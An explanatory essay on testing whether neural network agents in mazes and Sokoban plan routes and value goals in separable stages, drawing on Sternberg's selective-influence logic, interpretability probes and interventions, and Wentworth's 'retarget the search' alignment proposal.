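# Testing whether a neural network agent plans routes and chooses goals in separable stages

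## Planner, valuation and the agents in which they are sought

A neural network that steers an agent through a maze with two rewards, at the ends of different corridors, has to determine how to reach each reward and which one to go for. Suppose the left corridor ends after ten steps in a reward worth 5 points, the right corridor ends after four steps in a reward worth 3, and each step subtracts 0.1 points. Going left nets 4 points and going right nets 2.6, so an agent that maximizes its score goes left. If a wall then blocks the left corridor, and the shortest way round takes thirty steps, the left reward is still worth 5 points, but going left nets only 2, so going right is better.

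A route is a sequence of moves that leads from the agent's position (or a box's position, in box-pushing games) to one goal. A goal's worth is the reward for reaching it, and its route cost is the number of steps or the penalties incurred on the way. The planner is the part of a network's computation that produces routes. Valuation is the part that scores goals or routes and compares the scores. Goal choice is which reachable goal the agent then pursues.

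A trained network need not contain a separate planner and valuation, because no programmer writes them in. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the agent earns reward, and researchers must then work out what computation the network learned. The two parts are separable if an experimenter can change either one without changing how the other works.

### Four ways to settle both questions

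In the textbook arrangement, the network works out a route to the left reward and another to the right one, scores both, and picks the route with the higher score. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reserve the word "search" for roughly this kind of process, which generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. In such a network, the new wall lengthens the left route, which lowers its score, so the agent turns right.

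A network could also choose a goal first and route to it afterwards. It would settle on the left reward from simple cues, such as the reward's value and how near it looks, and then work out the moves. The wall might then have no effect on the choice, and the agent would take the thirty-step detour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) hints at such cues in a maze agent, reporting that the straight-line distance to the reward helped to predict whether the agent went there, even after controlling for the number of steps. This shows that something other than route length affects the choice, but not that the agent chooses before it routes.

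Alternatively, routes could compete while the network is still building them. Partial routes would grow through the maze at the same time, each suppressing the others, and the agent would choose the goal whose route survived. No separate step would combine a goal's value with how hard it is to reach. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe a winner-takes-all mechanism of this general kind in a network that plays a box-pushing game. Whether such a mechanism counts as valuation is partly a matter of definition, and the same group's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the phrase "sort of a value function".

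The last possibility is learned habit, in which the network has neither a planner nor valuation and uses many rules of thumb to map its observations directly to a move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main alternative to the hypothesis that its agent plans.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to which of these a network uses. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) deliberately defined planning by its effects: an agent that plans should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. They also considered a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and were reluctant to deny that it plans. This approach was reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves open how the network is organised internally, which is what separability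 is about.

Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans that influence its actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences. An agent can meet this definition without a separate valuation stage. For example, a network that extends a route, hits a wall and abandons the route has evaluated a plan in their sense, but it may never have compared the values of two goals. Real networks could also mix the arrangements, for instance by discarding hopeless goals early and planning routes to the rest.

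### Retargeting the search

The interest in separability comes largely from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a short recipe:

- find the system's internal concept of whatever aim the developers want it to have;
- find its internal search process;
- rewire the search so that it points at that concept.

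He called this "Just Retarget the Search". In the maze, this would mean finding where the network stores "left reward", replacing it with "right reward", and letting the planner find the new route.

The recipe depends on two assumptions, which Wentworth states. The system must have a usable internal concept of the intended aim, and training must have produced a general-purpose search process that accepts a new target. These assumptions require a goal slot that someone can change without changing the planner. A network that chooses a goal and then plans a route to it has such a slot. A network that plans a route to every candidate goal and then compares them has a set of scores instead, which an experimenter might still be able to edit. If routes compete within the network, it is hard to say where the slot would be, and a network of habits has no search to retarget.

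Commenters under the post doubted that planning and valuation can be separated so cleanly. One argument was that efficient search relies on shortcuts that suit a single goal. The chess program Stockfish is fast because it has specialised knowledge of which moves tend to win, and that knowledge would be little use for maximising the number of pawns it ever has. Wentworth argued in the same thread that many shortcuts depend on the environment instead. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance ignores the walls but is still a rough guide to how far away a point is, wherever the goal is.

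The main question is how much of what a planner has learned depends on the goals it was trained to reach. If the route computation in the two-reward maze works well only for the left corridor, because training nearly always sent the agent there, then putting a new goal in the slot will produce bad routes. Researchers can test this in small agents. Separating valuation from routing would not show which comes first. Wentworth also says that retargeting does not settle which aim to choose, and he did not think the plain version was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

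### Reading and changing a network's activations

The tests rely on a handful of techniques from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Some of them change when the reward moves from the left corridor to the right. The network's weights are fixed after training and stay the same from maze to maze.

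A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, and its activations are arranged in channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, with a value for each square or small patch. One channel might have high values along the walls and another a single peak at the reward. The network Mini and colleagues studied has 128 channels of 16 by 16 about halfway through, or 32,768 activations in all. They inspected the channels visually and picked out eleven that follow the reward's position.

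A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, and each round of this is called a tick. An agent may run several ticks before each move. A route that extends only a few squares into a corridor after one tick can extend further after the next.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations, such as whether the agent will turn left at a given junction. Bush and colleagues' simplest probes take the 32 activations *g* for one square and compute a score *w*·*g*, a weighted sum, for each of five answers: up, down, left, right or never. With only 160 weights, such a probe can't compute much of a route by itself. As a check, they trained other probes on the raw picture of the board, and these did far worse. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, so Taufeeque and colleagues say that a network "causally represents"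 a plan only if changing the activations changes the agent's behavior as the probe would predict.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a channel to zero. If the agent can still walk to either reward but no longer favours the better one, the channel probably mattered to valuation. If the agent starts bumping into walls, the damage is more likely to be in the planner. Zeroing can also break the network simply by putting it in a state that did not occur in training. In their work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this risk by erasing only what a channel had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute the rest.

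Steering means adding to activations or overwriting them to change behaviour. If a channel marks the reward's position, writing a high value at another square should send the agent there. Mini and colleagues did this with a single activation, and the agent often but not always headed for the new square.

An interchange intervention copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, an experimenter could copy the reward-tracking channels from a run on maze B into a run on maze A. The agent should then act as though the reward were where it is in maze B, so its behaviour should change only if the reward's location differs between the mazes. The copied activations are at least values the network produced itself, which is an advantage over values an experimenter makes up. Some papers call this technique resampling or activation patching.

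### Sokoban and the DRC network

Most of the evidence about routes comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares.

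The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking a box off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 points per step in Guez and colleagues' version and 0.1 in the later replication by Taufeeque and colleagues. The difference matters for anyone studying route penalties, because a fifty-step solution loses half a point in the original and 5 points in the replication. The value of the targets hardly varies. Every target earns the same reward and every box has to reach one, so the remaining choice is which box goes to which target, and in what order.

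Guez and colleagues at DeepMind designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most of this work examines. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs three ticks per move. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory, in which learned gates set how much old content to keep and how much new content to write. A ConvLSTM does this at every square of the grid, using the same filters everywhere.

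For each move, the network encodes the picture of the board and feeds the result to all three layers. It then runs through the layers three times, passing the top layer's output back to the bottom layer after each pass, so it performs nine layers of computation before every move. The memory carries over to the next move. The filters in these layers span only 3 by 3 squares, so information mostly travels between neighbouring squares, and a long route takes time to build. A shortcut summarises each channel over the whole board and sends the summary to every square.

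The network has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move. The value output is a single number that estimates the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. In training, Guez and colleagues multiplied a reward by 0.97 for each step of delay, so the 10 points for completing a level fifty steps later counted as about 2.2.

The value output scores the agent's whole situation rather than each goal or route separately, so it is not valuation in the sense meant here. The agent draws its moves from the policy output. During training, the value output serves as a baseline that makes updates to the policy less noisy.

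DRC agents are model-free, meaning they learn from reward without an explicit model of how the game works. Even so, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of the standard test levels after a billion steps of training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised their agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent, which is hard to explain by habit alone, though it doesn't rule habit out. Their copy has about 1.29 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model, so it is feasible to examine the channels one by one.

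### Maze agents and language models

Goal choice is easier to see in the convolutional maze agent, whose network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the 5 by 5 area at the top right of the maze. When experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues focused on what they call the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. This setup resembles the maze with two rewards, but here only the cheese gives a reward, so a preference for the corner reflects the agent's training history and not a difference in the goals' current value.

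Language models are a third kind of agent, and an awkward one to study. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate text grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model sees the whole grid, writes out some reasoning and then gives one move at a time. Because the prompt names the goal, an experimenter can change the goal by editing a sentence, but doing so reveals little about where the network represents it.

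The prompt does not fully control the choice of goal either. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Their probes recovered a coarse map of the grid from the activations, with the agent and the goal in roughly the right places. Changing the map was much harder. In preliminary patching experiments, the model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. A language model has no channels laid out like the grid, so an experimenter can't simply pick a square and write a new goal into it.

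## What it means to move one stage without the other

An experimenter who claims that an agent's planner and valuation are separable needs evidence that changing one did not change the other. Psychologists have long needed the same kind of evidence about people and animals, because they cannot take mental processes apart. Saul Sternberg set out the logic in detail in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001). He calls separability "separate modifiability" and counts parts that have it as modules.

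The evidence that two stages are separable is selective influence. The experimenter looks for two factors, F and G, that can each be set to different levels. Varying F should change the first stage but not the second, and varying G should change the second but not the first.

One of Sternberg's examples is an experiment by Seth Roberts (1981) on rats that had learned to press a lever for food. On some trials food became available a fixed time after a signal, and on others it never came. On trials without food, a rat pressed faster and faster until about the time food would normally have become available, then slowed down. Roberts used the time of this peak as a measure of the rat's internal clock, and the peak's height as a measure of the process that controls how fast the rat presses.

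Moving the food from 20 to 40 seconds after the signal shifted the peak in pressing by about 20 seconds and hardly changed its height (-1.3 presses a minute, standard error 2.5). Raising the share of trials with food from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the peak by 42 presses a minute and shifted it by only about a second. The pressing process uses the clock's reading, but each could still change without the other.

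Sternberg wants all four results, the two changes and the two invariances. Suppose a longer route to goal A changes the route that a probe decodes but doesn't affect some measure of valuation. That measure might be insensitive, so the experimenter needs to show that it responds when the goals' worths change. Similarly, if a change in worth doesn't affect the routes, this is weak evidence unless the change had an effect somewhere else. The invariances also need precise data, because noise can hide a real effect, so the experimenter has to say how small a change counts as none (equivalence tests do this formally).

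Sternberg adds that a factor should change how the parts run without adding, removing or replacing any of them. Lengthening a route from six steps to twelve probably meets this condition. Walling off one goal completely may not, since the agent would then have nothing to compare.

### Pure and composite measures

An experimenter can observe a planner only through measures such as a probe's output or the agent's next move. A measure is pure if it reflects one part of the process and composite if it reflects several. The time and height of the rat's peak are both meant to be pure. A person's reaction time is usually composite, because it includes the time taken to identify a stimulus and to choose a response.

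With a composite measure, the experimenter must also assume a rule for how the parts combine. If the rule is summation, and F and G each influence one part, the measure is

M(F, G) = u(F) + v(G),

where u and v are the two parts' contributions. Changing F then has the same effect on M whatever the level of G, so the effect of changing both factors is the sum of their separate effects. If the contributions multiply instead, the effects add only after taking logarithms. Without some rule of this kind, nobody can say what pattern separable parts ought to produce. Testing the rule also takes a factorial experiment, which combines every level of F with every level of G.

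In an agent, the decoded route to each goal is a candidate for a pure measure of the planner, but its purity is part of the theory under test, as Sternberg (2003) points out in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*. A probe trained to predict where the agent will walk is a composite measure, because its output depends on both planning and goal choice. If the values of the goals change and the agent heads for B instead of A, the probe's output will switch to B's route, even if the planner represented both routes all along. A better measure decodes the routes to A and B separately, whichever one the agent takes. This is only possible if the network represents both routes, and a network that picks a goal before planning a route may not.

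Goal choice also depends on several things: the value of each goal, the effort each route takes, and how valuation combines the two. A change of goal therefore does not by itself show which of these changed.

### When valuation depends on the route

If valuation takes route costs into account, lengthening the route to A should make the agent less likely to choose A. This does not count against separability. Sternberg distinguishes the operand, the information a process works on, from the operator, what the process does with it. A calculator that adds 2 and 3, then 2 and 4, gives two different answers, but it adds the same way both times. The route costs are part of valuation's operand, and its operator is the rule that subtracts each cost from the goal's worth and compares the results.

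A measure of valuation should therefore reflect the operator. It could be how much each extra step shifts the agent's preference, or how much each extra point of worth does. An experimenter who treats goal choice as a pure measure of valuation will find that worth affects only the choice, while route length affects both the route and the choice. Sternberg calls this kind of lopsided pattern "partial modularity". Even a fully separable planner and valuation would produce it whenever valuation takes route length into account.

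Researchers ran into this problem with signal detection theory, a standard account of how observers tell similar stimuli apart. In a typical experiment, an observer sees one of two lights and says whether it was the brighter one. According to the theory, a sensory process produces a noisy reading of the brightness, and a decision process compares that reading with a threshold. Researchers found a measure of the sensory process that rewards and penalties did not affect, but for years they could not find a measure of the decision process that stayed the same when the lights became easier to tell apart.

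Sternberg suggests that they may have varied the wrong thing. They had set the payoff for each kind of answer, but animals' biases seem to follow the share of rewards the animals collect from each answer, which also depends on how hard the lights are to tell apart. McCarthy and Davison (1984) controlled that share directly in an experiment with six pigeons. The birds' thresholds barely moved as the lights ranged from indistinguishable to easy to tell apart. The separation was only approximate, and a similar study with more extreme reward shares found a larger deviation from it.

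If a researcher marks the more valuable goal with a brighter colour, the colour might also help the agent's planner locate it. Changing the colour would then affect both goal choice and route planning, even if the two were separable. A failed test is therefore harder to interpret than a successful one, because the factors or the measures may be unsuitable, or the agent may not have two separate stages.

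Valuation depends on route length, so the experimenter needs two kinds of route change. The first replaces the six-step route to A through a northern corridor with a six-step route through a southern one. The decoded route changes but stays the same length, so the agent should choose A as often as before. The second replaces the six-step route with a twelve-step one, and the agent should then choose A less often, by an amount that reflects the six extra steps.

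The equal-cost change tests whether the agent keeps the same goal, and the cost-changing one tests whether the planner's output affects valuation. An agent that ignored routes when choosing its goal would pass the first test, so passing it does not show that valuation uses the planner's output. If the agent turns away from A after a cost-changing edit, the edit may simply have damaged valuation, so a shift of the predicted size is better evidence than a shift that is only in the right direction.

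The routes also have to match on any other cues the network uses to choose a goal, not just the number of steps. The maze agent's choice, for example, may depend on straight-line distance, which stays the same if the start and goal stay in place. But an agent might also have learned to avoid corridors with many turns. A route of equal length but with more turns could then change its choice even though valuation worked exactly as before. Trying several equal-length routes of different shapes would help detect this.

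### Two goals worked through

Suppose goals A and B are worth 10 and 8 points, and the route to each takes 6 steps at 0.5 points a step. The net values are 7 and 5, so the difference in A's favour, *d*, is 2. Suppose also that the agent chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(-*d*)).

This makes the two goals equally likely when *d* is zero and A more likely as *d* grows. The valuation rule is the same in every row of the table.

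| Condition | Route to A | Net value of A | Net value of B | *d* | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 steps, north | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.881 |
| A's route moved, same length | 6 steps, south | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Worths swapped | 6 steps, north | 5 | 7 | -2 | 0.119 |
| A's route lengthened | 12 steps | 4 | 5 | -1 | 0.269 |
| Worths swapped and A's route lengthened | 12 steps | 2 | 7 | -5 | 0.007 |

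The log-odds of choosing A are the natural logarithm of P(A) / (1 - P(A)), which equals *d* in this example. Swapping the worths lowers the log-odds by 4, and lengthening the route lowers them by 3. Doing both lowers them by 7, from 2 to -5, so the effects add.

The effects of the two changes do not add in probability. The swap alone lowers P(A) by 0.762 and the longer route alone lowers it by 0.612. These sum to 1.374, which is more than the starting value of 0.881. Making both changes lowers P(A) by 0.874. A researcher who analysed the probabilities would find a large interaction between the changes, and might wrongly conclude that the longer route had interfered with valuation.

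Log-odds are plausibly the right scale because policy networks commonly compute a score for each move and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The logarithm of the ratio between two moves' probabilities therefore equals the difference between their scores. At a junction where left leads to A and right leads to B, a researcher can read this difference directly. Treating it as proportional to the difference in net value is a further assumption, which training does not guarantee.

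Pooling can also create an interaction where there is none. For example, two mazes might have the same pair of worths but baselines *d* of 0 and 4, because their routes differ in length. Within each maze, the swap lowers the log-odds by 4 and the longer route lowers them by 3. If a researcher averages the choice probabilities over the two mazes and then takes log-odds, the baseline is 1.05, and the swap appears to lower it by 2.10 and the longer route by 1.50. If these effects added, both changes together would give -2.55, but the pooled result is -3.70. Computing the log-odds within each maze before averaging avoids this error.

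### Henson's objection

Sternberg (2011) restated his approach for brain research in *Modular processes in mind and brain*. In his commentary on that article, *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson (2011) argued that additive effects on a single composite measure are not evidence for two modules. A single part can produce additive effects, just as separable parts may.

His counterexample is a single module that works on one quantity, a weighted sum of F and G. If the measure is proportional to the module's output, the two factors have perfectly additive effects. An agent could do the same. A network without a separate planner might estimate the path lengths from patterns in the picture and feed them, together with the worths, into one sum:

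*d* = (worth of A - worth of B) - 0.5 × (steps to A - steps to B).

This would reproduce every value of *d* and P(A) in the table. The additivity would be real, but the network might not contain a set of routes to change.

According to Henson, interactions are no more informative. A measure may be a monotonic (always rising or always falling) but nonlinear function of what the module computes. For example, the curve that turns *d* into a probability made two additive effects interact. If the module's own operation is also nonlinear, a single module can even produce a crossover, where one factor's effect changes direction depending on the other factor.

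With only four conditions, a researcher could also choose the scale to suit the result. For example, the researcher could replace the probabilities 0.881, 0.269, 0.119 and 0.007 with the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, which keep the same order. Lengthening the route then lowers the score by 1 whether or not the worths are swapped, and swapping the worths lowers it by 2 at either route length. Such a rescaling exists whenever each change pushes the choice in a consistent direction and the four results are all different. The researcher should therefore fix the scale in advance. Testing several route lengths and several differences in worth also helps, because it leaves much less freedom to adjust the scale.

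Sternberg (2013) answered a similar objection in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, though he did not name Henson. Stafford and Gurney had discussed an experiment in which people named the colour of a printed word that sometimes spelled a different colour. The strength of the colour and the conflict with the word had additive effects on reaction time, and Stafford and Gurney claimed that a model with a single process could produce this too. Sternberg replied that additivity supports a theory with distinct processes but does not imply it, and that the same is true of any successful prediction made from a theory that has rivals. Choosing between the rivals takes further predictions, and sometimes a judgement of plausibility.

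He also argued that the alternative models that did produce additive effects still contained distinct processes that the factors influenced selectively. Those models cast doubt on whether the processes run one after another, which additivity alone does not settle. The effects in Stafford and Gurney's single-process model were not truly additive. If they had been, a conflicting word would have added the same amount of time at all five colour strengths, but in their simulation the added time varied from 1.00 to 1.77 units.

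This is a good answer to Stafford and Gurney, but it is less effective against Henson, whose single module is exactly additive by construction. Henson accepts that Sternberg claimed only "support" for his hypotheses, but worries that other people will read additivity as proof. Plausibility is also a weaker defence for neural networks than for people. Weighted sums are the basic operation of a network's layers, so training could easily produce a single sum of worth and distance cues.

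### What a second measure adds

Henson does accept selective effects on two separate measures as evidence against a single module, as long as each measure is monotonic. Suppose one probe decodes the length of the route to A, and another decodes how much more the network takes A to be worth than B. If the planner and valuation are separable, the results should look like this:

| Condition | Decoded length of A's route | Decoded worth of A minus B |
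|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 2 |
| Worths swapped | 6 | -2 |
| A's route lengthened | 12 | 2 |
| Both | 12 | -2 |

Suppose that both readings depend monotonically on a single number inside the network. Both readings rise from the swapped condition to the lengthened one, so they would have to move in the same direction as that number changes. But from the baseline to the condition with both changes, the first rises and the second falls, so they would have to move in opposite directions. These requirements contradict each other, so the readings can't both depend monotonically on one number. This conclusion doesn't depend on log-odds or any other combination rule.

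The test needs the fourth, crossed condition, which combines the swap with the longer route. Without it, both readings could depend on a single number that is lowest in the swapped condition, higher at baseline and highest with the longer route. Each reading would only have to stay flat over part of that number's range, as a probe's output may do near its maximum. Sternberg does not require a complete factorial experiment when the measures are pure, and Roberts left out one of his four combinations, but the crossed condition is needed here to rule out the single-number explanation.

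Ruling out that a single number represents both quantities is a modest result for a network with thousands of activations. Two probes could decode the quantities from the same layer even if every edit to one disturbed the other. Changing the maze and reading the probes therefore shows only that the network keeps the two kinds of information distinct. To show that the planner and valuation are separable, an experimenter has to change them inside the network.

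Henson raises a further difficulty. If one module feeds another, selective effects at two sites show only that there are at least two modules somewhere at or before those sites. If signals run in both directions, as they do in the DRC network that plays Sokoban, the modules could be anywhere in the network. But an experimenter can intervene on a network much more precisely than on a brain. If the activations that carry the routes are known, the experimenter can copy them from the baseline run at every tick, swap the worths, and check whether the log-odds still fall by 4.

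## Choosing a task and control agents for the test

An experimenter can swap the values of two goals only if the task has two goals and lets the agent skip one. The agent must also reach a junction where the two goals require different moves, so that the swap shows up in its behaviour. Sokoban does not meet the first condition.

### What the task must allow

The simplest suitable task is a maze with two goals, A and B, in which reaching either one ends the episode. The goals' rewards should vary between episodes and be visible to the agent. If A always gives a larger reward than B, training can build the preference for A into the weights, which leaves no signal representing the rewards for an experimenter to edit. Showing the rewards as two numbers beside the maze is safer than marking the better goal with a colour.

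A goal's worth and the length of the route to it should vary independently in training as well as in the test. If the more valuable goal were usually farther away, the network could learn to treat distance as a sign of worth, and lengthening a route would then also change the network's estimate of the goal's worth. If the more valuable goal were usually closer, the agent could earn almost full reward by always going to the closer goal, without comparing worths. Drawing the worths at random after laying out the maze avoids both problems.

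At least one goal also needs two routes of equal length. For example, a junction might have three exits, with up and down each leading to A in six steps through different corridors, and right leading to B. The agent's move at this junction shows both which goal it is going for and which route it is taking. If both routes to A began with the same move, an edit that switched the agent from one to the other would have no visible effect until the routes split.

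Starting the agent a few squares before the junction gives a recurrent network time to build its routes and the experimenter time to change them. Each episode should use a new layout, because an agent trained on twenty mazes could memorise the moves for each. Many layouts should have walls that make straight-line distance misleading, or an agent without a planner could do well.

### Why standard Sokoban is unsuitable

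Every box in Sokoban has to reach a target, so giving the targets different values would not let the agent choose between them. If one were worth 5 points and another 1, every complete solution would still earn 6 points from the two, and only the order of filling them could matter. With Guez and colleagues' discount of 0.97 per step and ten steps between the two boxes, the total discounted from the moment the first box lands is 5.74 points if the agent fills the 5-point target first and 4.69 if it fills that target second. An agent might therefore prefer one order, but the layout often forces an order because one box blocks another.

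*Searching for Goals*, a blog post about an agent in a different game, describes retargeting as infeasible in the box-pushing game where Taufeeque, Bush and their colleagues found planning. A modified version of that game could work if each level had one box and two targets of different worth, and ended when the box reached either target. The network would need retraining on this version, and pushes would still be hard to undo. A change of route could easily make one target unreachable, which would remove an option instead of changing how hard it is to reach.

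An agent in a maze can walk back, but Mini and colleagues' cheese maze has only one reward, so there are no two reward values to swap.

### One policy fits many rewards

Even in a well-designed maze, an agent's moves don't show how the network produces them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They showed that an observer who doesn't assume people act rationally can't infer their preferences from their actions alone.

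In their notation, a policy π gives a move for every state, a reward function R assigns a number to every move in every state, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π. Here, "decision rule" is a less confusing name for p, because p covers everything between reward and action, including comparing goals.

Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some decision rule makes the two fit. The proof takes one line: choose the rule that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Consider an agent that turns left at a junction where left leads to A and right leads to B. At least four explanations fit:

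- The agent maximizes reward, and A is worth more than B.
- The agent ignores reward and turns left whatever the goals are worth.
- The agent takes whichever move pays most immediately, and turning left itself pays 1 point while turning right pays nothing.
- The agent takes whichever move pays least, and turning left costs 1 point while turning right costs nothing.

Watching the agent in more mazes does not help, since the last three explanations would fit any set of moves. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

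Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any program that outputs a pair that fits the policy can also compute the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the last three explanations. In a reasonable programming language, those three explanations are therefore about as short as the shortest one. Reversing the sign of both the decision rule and the reward also adds only a few instructions, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that seeks A from one that hates A and reliably does the opposite of what it wants.

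They also argued, less formally, that a reasonable account of a human is more complex than these degenerate ones, because human biases take so much detail to describe. This argument is less convincing for a maze agent, since "maximize worth minus step costs" is a short description. But the degenerate explanations would be only slightly longer, so a preference for short programs would still not be enough to rule them out.

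Breaking the tie requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the decision rule that observation alone cannot supply. In the maze, the experimenter can assume that the agent's reward is the number displayed for the goal it reaches, minus the step costs. This rules out a reward for turning left in itself. The experimenter can then test the decision rule by swapping the displayed numbers. If the agent switches to B, it is not ignoring reward, and if it goes for the higher number, it is not minimizing reward.

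These assumptions still don't show how the network computes its response. A lookup table with an entry for every maze and every pair of worths could produce the same moves as a network that plans both routes and compares them. Only the planning network has routes to edit, so intervening inside the agents can distinguish them even when they behave identically.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor a network's internal states can give an objective measure of goal-directedness. In one of their examples, a mouse lives in a grid where every path ends in the same black hole, so random wandering looks just like pursuit of the black hole. A task with two goals that have different payoffs avoids this particular problem.

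Another of their objections is harder to avoid. An observer has trouble telling a goal from a more specific version of it, such as cheese in general from this piece of cheese. In the maze, the agent might be pursuing the higher number wherever it appears or only when it appears on the left, so the experimenter has to vary both the numbers and their positions to find out. But testing separability does not require deciding whether the agent truly has a goal, because separability is a narrower claim about how editing a particular part of the network affects routes and choices.

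### Revaluation tests

Behavioural tests can still rule out some kinds of learner. In a revaluation test, the experimenter changes a distant part of the environment, lets the agent learn about the change at that location, and then records the agent's first choice from the starting position. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated several learners on grid versions of Edward Tolman's rat maze experiments.

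In their test of reward revaluation, the agent first explores a maze that contains no reward. The experimenter then repeatedly places it on a square that now has a reward, without letting it walk there, and finally returns it to the start. In transition revaluation, the agent first learns the shortest path to a reward. The experimenter then blocks the path and places the agent beside the barrier, so that it discovers the path is closed. In policy revaluation, a larger reward appears in a part of the maze that the agent has learned to pass by.

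A model-free learner stores the total reward it expects from each square. When it finds out about a distant change, the value stored for the starting square stays the same until the agent walks the path between them again. A learner with a successor representation stores how often it expects to visit every other square from each square, with later visits counting for less. It stores the immediate rewards separately and multiplies the two to estimate total reward.

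The agent therefore adjusts its choices at once to a new reward but not to a new barrier, because it corrects its predictions only for the square beside the barrier. Its predictions for squares further back still include a path through the barrier.

Russek and colleagues also simulated a learner that stores single steps and recomputes its long-range predictions before each choice. It finds the detour, but it bases those predictions on its old choices at later junctions, so it misses a new reward in a corridor it never used to enter. A full model-based learner recomputes the best move in every square.

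| Learner | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | fails | fails | fails |
| Successor representation, stored | adapts | fails | fails |
| Successor representation, recomputed | adapts | adapts | fails |
| Full model-based | adapts | adapts | adapts |

Changing the learning rates or other parameters could make a successful learner fail, but never made a failing one succeed.

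People show part of the successor pattern. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that participants adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* also describes the task. Participants first learned two sequences of three stimuli, and the two sequences led to different rewards. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final stimuli exchanged, before choosing between the two starting stimuli. Either exchange reverses which starting stimulus is better.

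However, this pattern has more than one explanation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a related task with 520 people and finds that a model-based learner could also account for the results if it learned about rewards faster than about transitions. In the paper's simulations, successor learners produced the expected pattern only when they discounted future rewards heavily. With weak discounting, they failed every kind of revaluation. An experimenter should therefore simulate the learners in the actual maze before relying on the table.

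The tests also assume an agent that learns during the experiment. A network with fixed weights that sees the whole maze has an easier task, because its input shows the new wall or the new worth. It could pass with a habit from training, such as avoiding corridors with a wall across them. If the agent has memory and a limited view, the experimenter could show the change early and hide it before the junction, so that the agent has to combine it with what it remembers of the maze. Failure is informative for both kinds of agent, because an agent that repeatedly heads into a visibly blocked corridor is not choosing its goal from up-to-date routes.

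### Successor features as a positive control

Before testing a network of unknown structure, the experimenter should run the same probes and edits on agents whose structure is known. If the method finds separate stages in an agent without them, or misses them in an agent built to have them, its result on a trained network is weak evidence. The controls also show how large a side effect the method measures when the true side effect is zero.

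An agent with successor features is a good positive control. André Barreto and colleagues introduced these in 2017 as a generalisation of the successor representation. A list of features describes each step, such as whether it reaches A, and the immediate reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights w. The agent learns ψ(s,a), the total of each feature it expects after making move a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The value of the move is

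Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w.

An experimenter can change w, and with it the values, while every entry of ψ stays as it was.

But ψ depends on how the agent behaved when it learned ψ. Suppose left leads to A, and right leads to a second junction where the agent can go to B or C. A, B and C are worth 5, 4 and 1, and steps carry no penalty. The agent has learned to go to B at the second junction. With one feature per goal and no discounting, ψ is (1, 0, 0) for left and (0, 1, 0) for right, so left has a value of 5 and right has a value of 4.

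If B's worth rises to 8, the value of right rises to 8 and the agent correctly turns right. If C's worth rises to 8 instead, the value of right stays at 4 because ψ includes no expected visits to C, so the agent goes left for 5 points when it could have had 8. It would choose C if it started at the second junction. The predictions in ψ still reflect the old preference for B over C, so changing w replaces only part of the old valuation.

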